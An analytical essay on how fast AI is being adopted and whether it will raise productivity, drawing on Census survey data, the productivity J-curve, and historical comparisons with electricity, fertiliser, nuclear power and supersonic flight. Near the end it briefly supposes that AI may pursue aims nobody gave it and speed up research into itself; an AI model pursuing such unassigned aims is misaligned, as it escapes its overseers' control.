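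In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the software developer Willison reports that about 12 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30 per cent in February 2026. Most of that increase comes from the change to the question. Willison had also reproduced a widely shared chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large firms giving up on AI. A year later, use was rising in firms of every size and had reached 41 per cent among the largest.

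Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census figures, gives the whole series under the new question. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 19.5 per cent in early May 2026, 21.8 per cent in late July and 24.6 per cent in early October. The Bureau's own summary gives a consistent range of 17 to 20 per cent between December and May. Growth sped up, from 2.2 percentage points in the first 24 weeks to 5.1 points in the next 22.

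In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions to comply with an executive order. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new wording does not seem to have confused many firms.

Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' plans with their behaviour six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, more than 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise found that about 9 per cent of firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI by the middle of the year, which matched the actual share. Firms' plans are therefore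 a fair guide to their AI use over the next six months, though nobody has shown the same for plans further ahead.

Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things. The Census Bureau gives a shop with four workers the same weight as a company with 40,000, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32 per cent of workers. People may also use AI at work without telling their managers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of people in a separate survey used generative AI for work in November 2025.

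At the top of the range, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The figure was 86 per cent in a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses that had been through the bank's own training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener on new tools than most, and only 15 per cent of them had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

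| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, old question | US employers | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | About 9%, June 2025 |
| Census, new question | US employers | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6%, October 2026 |
| Census, counted by workers | US employers | Any business function, past two weeks | 32%, winter 2025–26 |
| Allen | Individuals | Generative AI for work | 41%, November 2025 |
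| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69%, early 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | Graduates of its programme | Business uses AI | 86%, August 2026 |

Forecasters can make AI look fast or slow by choosing different figures from this table. Comparing a figure from one row with an earlier figure from another is even more misleading, because the difference may come entirely from the rows' different definitions.

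### AI beside motors, computers and the internet

Comparisons with earlier technologies have the same problem. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made the best-known one in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In their August 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of working-age American adults had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent three years after the first mass-market model, and the internet also spread more slowly than generative AI. At work, generative AI spread about as fast as the personal computer had. In a 2025 update, they put overall use at about 55 per cent.

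Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive in the 1980s, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that few people who had tried AI used it much. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that workers used AI for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours in 2024. If AI makes those hours 25 per cent more productive, productivity across the economy rises by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that, measured by hours of use, AI may have spread much more slowly than the computer.

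*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects to comparing AI with the computer. It suggests social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. It also points out that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own systems. The second objection is stronger, and it matters more as AI improves. An AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps) that works overnight adds nothing to the hours people spend using AI, though it may add a good deal to output. But the comparison with smartphones doesn't help much with the economic question, because nearly everyone had a smartphone within about a decade and American productivity grew slowly in that decade.

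Whether AI is spreading faster than electricity did in factories depends on the measure, and any comparison is rough. AI is ahead by the number of firms using it. The Census figure rose by about 8 percentage points a year between November 2025 and October 2026, and at that pace half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2029. Electric motors took about two decades to reach half of factory power. But a firm counts as an AI user if one employee asked a chatbot one question in the past two weeks. A similarly loose standard would have counted the Taftville mill as fully electrified, even though it had motors in the basement and still used its old shafts.

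The share of working hours spent using generative AI is a closer counterpart to electric motors' share of factory power, since both measure how much of the work depends on the technology. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI's share of hours rose from 4.1 per cent in November 2024 to 5.7 per cent in August 2025, or about 2 points a year. Electric motors' share of factory power also rose by about 2 points a year between 1899 and 1909. The match is partly luck, since the AI figure depends on nine months of people's estimates of their own time. Still, it suggests that AI is not obviously spreading through work faster than electricity did, though it has reached individuals far faster.

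### How strong the limits are

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Their main example is a tool that the health records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

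Health care does not look slow to adopt AI in the Census figures, however. In early October 2026, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used it, compared with 24.6 per cent of all firms. Nursing and residential homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar services. The survey doesn't record what businesses used it for. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often to transcribe notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Those figures are old, but they fit the idea that safety concerns delay particular uses of AI and leave a profession free to adopt others quickly.

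Radiology is often used to test predictions about jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan points out that official projections now show the profession growing for decades, and that this does not seem to depend on radiologists still being better than AI at any skill. He takes this as a sign that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Cheaper scans could also lead doctors to order more of them, which would keep radiologists busy even if AI did much of the reading.

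The two men also think slow adoption will slow invention. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies had to collect experience on real roads and improve the cars step by step. If every field works this way, each generation of AI has to wait until people have put the previous one to use.

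Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a possible way around this, in which an AI that becomes extremely good at tasks with quick feedback develops general skills that carry over to tasks with slower feedback. Programming gives quick feedback because a computer can test code in seconds. Whether the skills transfer to work like running a hospital has to be tested, and the answer probably differs by field.

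Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a more radical objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks AI that improves itself could overwhelm the ordinary limits, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny because they think those limits lie outside the technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of their near-term forecast and says they are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that the slowness of institutions is little evidence about AI itself, so a gradual start does not mean the final change will be ordinary.

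That complaint is fair, but it concerns size. The weakest step in the argument about speed is the third, the appeal to history. The cost of getting electricity limited its adoption, and AI mostly lacks that limit. Fiszbein and colleagues found that factories reorganised within ten years where hydropower made electricity cheap. AI is cheap almost everywhere, so those factories are a better guide for a single firm than the national average is. A decade is still slow for people who expect everything to change by 2030, but it is much shorter than "decades".

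### From faster coding to more software

Most of the evidence on AI's effect on output comes from studies of people working on single tasks, and much of it is favourable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer support workers resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. In three randomised experiments with nearly 4,900 software developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that those with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

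Not every study has found that AI speeds up work. In 2025 METR, the group that tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since. When METR repeated the experiment, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR did not trust them, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. People who can misjudge their own speed this badly can't reliably tell a survey how much time AI saves them.

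Gains on individual tasks also shrink before they reach finished products. According to MIT Sloan's account of Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple formula shows how both could be true. Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding *k* times as fast. The number of releases from the same amount of work then rises by a factor of

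1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If activity is a fair measure of speed, *k* is 2.8. Releases rose by a factor of 1.3, which implies that coding is about 36 per cent of the work. The other 64 per cent is deciding what to build, checking the code and everything else. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56 per cent unless people also sped up the rest. Group drive in factories was limited in the same way, because the coal it saved was a small part of total costs. The 36 per cent is only illustrative, since AI may produce a lot of code that nobody needed.

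Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that AI can set off an arms race, in which each side produces more and society gains little. App downloads may be flat for a similar reason, if new apps compete for a fixed amount of people's attention. Reorganising the work would not help in that case, because the limit is customer demand.

Effects on whole firms are smaller still. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. If AI made those hours 25 per cent more productive, the overall gain would be about 0.9 per cent. Few executives could notice a change that small among everything else that affects their firm.

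Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) followed about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where AI should be most useful. Users saved about 3 per cent of their time, but two years after ChatGPT appeared their pay and hours had not measurably changed.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* is often cited as a sign that AI is disappointing. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were using AI agents widely, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The profit figure counts how many firms saw an effect, not how large it was, so it would have stayed at 37 per cent even if every one of those firms had doubled its gain. It also relies on managers' own judgement of what caused a change in profit, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

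### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers one explanation for why productivity statistics can be weak even when new tools are useful. Complementary investment, such as training people and cleaning up data, brings benefits for years. National statisticians count the hours workers spend on it but mostly don't count the result as output.

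A made-up firm shows the effect. It has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For three years, ten of them stop making goods to reorganise the business around AI. Each year of that work raises every worker's productivity by 2 per cent of its original level from then on. In the fourth year, all 100 make goods again.

| Year | Workers making goods | Goods (measured output) | Reorganisation (not measured) | True output |
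|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 91.8 | 10.2 | 102 |
| 3 | 90 | 93.6 | 10.4 | 104 |
| 4 | 100 | 106 | 0 | 106 |

The last two columns value the reorganisers' work at what they could have produced instead. True output never falls, and after the first year it grows by 2 units a year. Measured output shows a slump and a surge that did not happen. It drops by 10 per cent, stays below its starting point for three years and then rises by 13 per cent in one year, forming a J-shaped curve.

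For total factor productivity the error is roughly

true growth − measured growth = *s*_I · *g*_I − *s*_K · *g*_K

where *g*_I is the growth of the hidden investment and *s*_I is its size relative to output. *g*_K is the growth of the stock of hidden capital that past investment has built up, and *s*_K is the share of income that this capital earns. Early on, investment grows quickly from nothing while the stock is tiny, so the first term is larger and the statistics understate progress. Later the stock is large and still growing while investment has levelled off, so the statistics give the technology credit for gains that firms had already paid for.

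Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate the unmeasured capital that firms build up when they reorganise to use computers. They reasoned that investors will pay more for a firm that has already reorganised. Counting this capital made American total factor productivity almost 16 per cent higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The method is indirect, because share prices also rise when a firm gains a monopoly or investors become too optimistic.

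McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the productivity J-curve in AI adoption, using Census data on American manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI for industrial uses tended to lose productivity at first, and earlier adopters did better later. This is direct evidence that a dip can happen, although the data end in 2021, before generative AI was widely used.

The J-curve cannot explain every weak result. If a firm spends 1 per cent of its workers' time on reorganising, the dip in measured productivity can't be much more than 1 per cent. A dip large enough to hide a transformative gain would need a very large unmeasured investment, and 1.5 hours of executives' time a week does not seem large enough.

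### Telling a delay from a small effect

Current statistics fit both the prediction that AI's productivity gains will come late and the prediction that they will be small, and the two are easy to confuse. Narayanan notes that the internet came to mediate most knowledge work over a few decades, yet had only a small effect on productivity. Using the internet as the model for AI therefore implies modest gains even in the long run, whereas using electricity implies a surge after a long wait.

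The most useful data would come from firms that have already reorganised. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18 per cent of the businesses using AI said they had fully integrated it. If AI's gains are only delayed, these firms should be pulling ahead of similar firms that only bought subscriptions, as the factories near hydropower did. If they gain little more than those firms, waiting longer is unlikely to help. Researchers would need records from before and after integration, because well-run firms are likely to integrate AI first.

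Firms going through a J-curve should also show signs of hidden investment. They would be moving staff from production to redesign, spending heavily on training and consultants, and reporting in surveys that the work had reduced their output. Spending on data centres is not a sign of hidden investment, because statisticians already count it as investment. If firms report heavy AI use but hardly any reorganisation, the J-curve is a poor explanation for weak results, although they may still reorganise later.

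Researchers could track software releases and downloads for several more years. If checking and planning are delaying releases, releases should start to catch up with coding activity as teams change those steps. If customers have no use for more software, releases may rise while downloads and revenue stay flat.

The breadth of any productivity gains would also be informative. A surge confined to software and customer support would not resemble the 1920s, when productivity growth sped up in nearly all of American manufacturing.

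The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent on average over the next three years, with output 0.8 per cent higher and employment 0.7 per cent lower. Their employees expect AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. Even if the executives are right, AI would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth until 2029, whereas productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

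## Collections of cases: sudden jumps, side effects and technologies that stalled

Economists who compare AI with electric motors have chosen a technology they already know succeeded. The long wait for motors ended in the productivity surge of the 1920s, which seems to be a reason for patience with AI, but some technologies never deliver the gains people wait for. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, compares AI with steam power, electricity and information technology, and concludes that its full economic effects will take time. Since all three succeeded, they can suggest how long a successful technology takes to have its full effects, but not how likely AI is to succeed.

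Researchers try to correct this by collecting many cases under a stated rule. How much a collection helps depends on the rule, especially whether it includes failures.

### Why successes can't show the odds

Suppose that people once expected 20 technologies to transform society, and that five did. The success rate was 25 per cent. If people had expected the same of 200 technologies and only those five had succeeded, the rate would have been 2.5 per cent. A book about the five successes would be identical in both cases, so readers could not work out the success rate from it, however detailed it was.

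Looking for features that the successes share doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all five improved quickly and attracted heavy investment, as AI does. If ten of the 15 failures did too, then 15 technologies had these features and five of them succeeded, which is 33 per cent. Having the features raises a technology's chances only slightly. In general,

odds with the feature = original odds × (share of successes that had it ÷ share of failures that had it)

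Here the original odds are 5 to 15, or 1/3, and the fraction in brackets is 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5. Multiplying them gives new odds of 1 to 2. A historian who studies only successes cannot learn from them what share of the failures had the feature.

### Twenty-four general purpose technologies

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general purpose technologies in a 2005 book on long-run growth. The table groups them by date and shows the length of each period divided by the number of technologies that arrived in it.

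| Period | Technologies | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9000–1200 BC | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 1,100 years |
| 1200 BC–AD 1770 | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing | 1,000 years |
| 1770–1900 | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 22 years |
| 1900–2005 | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology | 13 years |

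In a later review, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, gave six tests that a technology must pass:

1. It develops together with the technologies that support it, as computers help to design the chips for new computers.
2. It makes possible many inventions that would otherwise be impossible or too expensive.
3. Some of those inventions change the economy, society or politics.
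4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has many uses, or a single use that most of the economy needs, as railways do.
6. It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

The substitutes test excludes trivial inventions such as the felt-tipped pen, which the historian Alexander Field had raised as an awkward case. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, object that it would also exclude electricity, because gas companies competed fiercely with electricity companies for household customers in the 1930s. Bekar and his co-authors can answer that gas could never have run a computer, but an observer in the early 1930s could not have given that answer, because electronic computers did not yet exist. The test is much easier to apply in hindsight, which makes it less useful for judging AI now.

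Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review titled *Economic Transformations*, found the category loosely defined in other ways. He noted that ships qualify because they can carry almost anything, but screws do not, even though nearly every machine contains them. He also asked why the wheel counts but the pulley, lever and ball bearing do not.

The rate at which these technologies arrive therefore depends on which ones scholars count. The list has 14 between 1770 and 2005, or one every 17 years. Scholars who accept only steam, electricity and computing would get about one every 80 years. The list counts the internal combustion engine, the car and the aeroplane separately, although most early cars and aeroplanes used that engine. It also includes nanotechnology largely for its potential. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from counting recent technologies more generously than old ones.

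In *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, Carlaw and Lipsey built a growth model in which a new general purpose technology arrives every 35 years on average. The share of its potential that is available after *t* years is

e^(−7 + 0.07*t*) / (1 + e^(−7 + 0.07*t*))

This gives 10 per cent after 69 years, half after 100 and 90 per cent after 131. At that pace, nearly four such technologies would be between invention and maturity at any time. Carlaw and Lipsey chose these numbers to make their model reproduce known facts about growth, so the numbers are assumptions rather than measurements. Because the technologies overlap, no single one determines the path of the whole economy in their simulation.

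Bekar and colleagues also point out that a slump followed by a surge is inevitable only in the early theories. Lasers pass all six tests, but they fitted easily into the existing economy and caused no such disruption. Classifying AI as a general purpose technology therefore doesn't predict a J-curve or a large gain. Hydrogen fuel cells had many characteristics of a general purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread. A forecaster needs to count cases like this, but the list of 24 omits them because it includes only technologies in wide use.

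### Sudden jumps in technological progress

AI Impacts collected cases to learn how often technology jumps ahead of its past rate of progress. It examined 38 trends, ranging from bridge spans to the price of books, and including one on penicillin and syphilis. AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019) credits the work to several people over at least 2015 to 2019. They looked for trends in which they expected jumps, and the magazine Discover reported that they paid members of the public for suggestions.

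As with syphilis, the researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress, extending the earlier trend as either a straight line or an exponential curve. The choice of curve makes a large difference for explosives. Over about 1,000 years, their power relative to the same weight of TNT rose from 0.5 to 2, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. That jump equals 3 million years of progress on a straight line, or about 5,600 years on an exponential curve that quadruples every 1,000 years. Both figures are far above the study's 100-year threshold for a large jump.

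*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large jumps in trends clear enough for her to be confident. Five more caused clear jumps equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and another 48 departed from trends too erratic for this to be remarkable. Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and two of those came from telegraph cables. The 1858 cable failed after about a month, and nobody completed a working replacement until 1866.

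Some of the largest jumps had little lasting effect. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of the trend. If ship sizes were already accelerating towards a limit, as naval records suggest, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and shipbuilders took about 40 years to exceed its size on many measures. The German army's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly.

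Other jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they first crossed without stopping, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. A similar jump could happen in a job where AI is useful only after it can complete every step without help.

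Large jumps were rare, at about one per trend every 1,000 years, or roughly a 1 per cent chance per decade for any given trend. The chance is probably lower for an ordinary trend, since the researchers sought out jumpy ones. But large jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress measured, averaged across trends. The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump of some size. If this pattern holds, a sudden advance in AI is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, although Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

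Jumps were more common in particular features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in broader measures. The 16 trends for such features averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Even nuclear weapons show no clear jump in the cost of an explosion of a given size. A leap in one AI test score is therefore weak evidence of a similar leap in AI's economic value. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps. The printing press and Eli Whitney's cotton gin, though famous, also produced no jumps that stood out clearly from noisy records.

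Grace admits that much of the data is unreliable and that the method required many judgements. She would not have been surprised if further checking had changed the list of ten by one or two events, but would have been surprised by a change of more than three. The selection of trends is a more serious limitation, because it means the study can suggest an upper bound on how common jumps are but not their true frequency.

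### Fertiliser and explosives

A count of successes also leaves out what a success cost. Synthetic fertiliser is a particularly clear case because its greatest benefit and one of its worst uses come from the same chemistry. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but most can't use the nitrogen in the air, whose atoms are locked together in pairs. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia at high temperature and pressure over a metal catalyst:

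N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned this into an industrial process, and their first factory opened at Oppau in 1913. Farmers can fertilize crops with ammonia or compounds made from it. Factories can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which is used to make explosives such as TNT. These explosives release energy partly because their nitrogen atoms pair up again.

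Before 1914 Germany imported its nitrates from Chile. The British navy cut off this supply when war began, and BASF started converting ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale in 1915. Historians generally think that Germany would otherwise have run out of munitions well before 1918. Muehlhauser relied on this link between industrial and military technology when he used war-making capacity as a measure of technology in general.

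The scientist Vaclav Smil estimated that about two fifths of the world's people depended on synthetic nitrogen for their food around 2000, and later researchers have put the share at nearly half. These estimates assume present diets and farming methods, so they don't show how many people would have died without the invention. People might have eaten less meat, grown more beans (which host bacteria that capture nitrogen) or had fewer children. Fertiliser still washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen, and stores of ammonium nitrate sometimes explode, as one did in Beirut in 2020, killing more than 200 people.

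In Qadri and colleagues' terms, the link between food and explosives is structural. It follows from the chemistry, so no government could have kept the benefit and abolished the danger. The size of the harm was contingent because it depended on a war, on how much fertiliser farmers spread and on how carefully people stored it. AI that can design useful molecules may have a similar structural link to harm, because the knowledge that helps a chemist avoid a poison also helps someone make one. The history of ammonia suggests that such a technology can be enormously beneficial on balance, but not that every such technology will do more good than harm.

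### How many lives did the Green Revolution save?

Fertiliser made ears of wheat so heavy that tall plants fell over. In Mexico the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, bred short, stiff-stemmed varieties that stayed upright. Farmers in India and Pakistan planted them from the mid-1960s, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Breeders did the same for rice. The spread of these new seeds, with the fertiliser and irrigation they needed, became known as the Green Revolution.

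Muehlhauser repeats some of the largest claims about the Green Revolution: that it saved over a billion people from starvation, turned India from a country facing famine into a wheat exporter and helped start the rise of several Asian economies. He adds that nobody can establish these effects with any certainty. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1997 that Borlaug's kind of farming "may have prevented a billion deaths".

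A billion is hard to believe as a count of deaths prevented. The development researcher Stephen Devereux estimated that famines killed about 70 million people in the whole twentieth century, so the new seeds would have had to prevent about 14 times as many deaths as those famines caused. Hunger also kills outside famines, but a billion is more plausible as the number of people who ate the extra grain. Without it, many of them would have found other food at a higher price.

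More careful estimates are still very large. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin calculated in 2003 that without the new varieties, people in developing countries would have eaten 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories in 2000. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) compared about 600,000 births in places that gained access to the seeds at different times, and found that the seeds cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points from a baseline of 18 per cent.

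The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argues that food production in India grew no faster after the new wheat was introduced than before, and that the main change was a larger share of wheat in people's diets. His argument weakens the claim that the new wheat rescued India from famine, but it has less bearing on the infant mortality results, which cover many countries. Farmers with irrigation gained most, while much of Africa gained little. Wells in the Indian state of Punjab are also running dry.

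Muehlhauser told the story to argue that the Rockefeller Foundation could not have known how large the effect would be, and that one such success can make up for many failed charitable projects. One success is enough to support that argument, but predicting the effects of a particular technology also requires knowing about the failed projects.

### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". By the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had only about 100 that year. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about a sixth in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9 per cent.

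American nuclear power began to decline before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although people often date the decline to the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. One explanation for the decline is public fear and regulation. Regulators were already tightening their rules before the accident, so regulation remains a possible cause. Another is slower growth in demand. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double in a decade, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis.

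Cost may be the main reason nuclear power stalled in the United States, although regulation caused some of that cost. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that later American plants built to a standard design cost more than the first ones. Indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. France, with one state-owned utility and a few repeated designs, still gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors. The American stall was therefore at least partly contingent, though French construction costs rose too.

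Supersonic passenger flight stalled more completely. In the 1960s American officials forecast a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Two airlines flew 14 Concordes, from 1976 to 2003. One explanation is that the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 to protect people from sonic booms. The other is that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet.

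The ban did not apply over the North Atlantic, yet no other airline bought the plane, which is some evidence for the cost explanation. Critics of the ban can reply that it left manufacturers with too small a market to pay for a better second model. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, so companies may eventually find out whether the ban was holding them back.

High-temperature superconductors stalled even though their discovery was one of the ten largest jumps AI Impacts found. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In 1987 the record temperature rose from roughly 30 degrees above absolute zero to more than 90, which allowed cooling with cheap liquid nitrogen. Many people expected lossless power lines and levitating trains. But the new materials were brittle ceramics that have been difficult and expensive to make into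 long wires.

AI could stall for similar reasons if it costs too much to run, if governments restrict it, or if demand is lower than developers assumed when they built data centres. Cave and colleagues describe another risk, which economists call excess volatility. New versions of a technology may replace one another so fast that other firms never finish building products on any of them. This is plausible for AI because companies release new models within months of each other, although a newer model can often replace an older one inside the same product.

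### What to compare AI with

A fair comparison class would be chosen using only what people knew before the outcome. It could include every technology that well-informed people expected to change most of the economy and that attracted investment on a scale comparable with AI. Electricity, computers and the internet would be in it, along with nuclear power, supersonic flight, fuel cells, high-temperature superconductors and nanotechnology. Compiling it would require searching old forecasts and budgets, because people remember failed predictions less well than successful inventions.

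Forecasters could then narrow the class as they learned more about AI. About a quarter of American firms already use AI, so cases that never reached ordinary customers, such as most of the hoped-for uses of superconductors, have become less relevant. Nuclear power remains relevant because it stalled after becoming a major source of electricity.

Researchers disagree about which features should define the reference class, and this choice can determine the answer. If a class has produced *r* new members a year, the chance of at least one in the next decade is 1 − e^(−10*r*).

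| Comparison class | Past cases | Chance of a new one in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | 2 in 10,000 years | 0.2% |
| General purpose technologies, short list | 3 in 235 years | 12% |
| General purpose technologies, long list | 14 in 235 years | 45% |

These figures are starting points, before considering evidence about AI itself. They refer to changes of very different sizes, so the starting figure differs about 200-fold depending on whether AI is compared to the car or to farming. They also assume a constant rate, which the table of 24 technologies makes doubtful.

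Severini (2025) argues that debates over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than factual ones about AI. The choice of reference class supports him to an extent, since no test of an AI system can show whether cars and ploughs belong on the same list. But facts about AI can rule some classes out. If AI systems came to do most paid work, comparing them with lasers or aeroplanes would make little sense, because none of the technologies on the long list did that.

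## Theory: properties of AI that the past technologies lacked

A historical analogy can fail if AI has a property that stops the old effect from recurring. Steam engines and electric motors, for example, never did most of the thinking that employers pay for and never ran their own research, but AI might do either. Economists and writers on AI safety have proposed five such properties: AI may replace human thought in general, speed up research into itself, pursue aims that nobody gave it, come from a handful of private firms, and cause sudden harm across the whole world.

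### Horses, people and new tasks

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief expected the human role in production to shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased" until tractors had replaced all the horses. He had held a similar view since at least 1952, when he wrote that he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job.

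For a long time horses had seemed safe too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on a discussion forum, describes how they survived canals and railways. A horse towing a canal barge could move about 50 times as much weight as one pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to reduce the need for horses. But cheaper transport led people to send more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the coach trade between cities. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But horses still carried people and goods from the stations to their destinations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

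The internal combustion engine was different because engineers gradually made it good enough for nearly every job that horses did. The change looked slow at first, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, treat the tractor as a replacement for equipment that farmers already owned, and conclude that the switch was much faster than historians had generally thought. By 1960 the number of American horses had fallen 85 per cent from its peak.

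People have fared much better than horses so far. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when Leontief repeated his warning in 1982, but Conversable Economist (2016) points out that it later fell and stayed low for several long periods. *The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) offers an explanation. In its model, making goods involves many tasks, and firms give each one to a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but people also invent new and more complex tasks, and workers, unlike horses, are better than machines at these. Railways, for instance, replaced stagecoach drivers but created work for engineers, conductors and managers.

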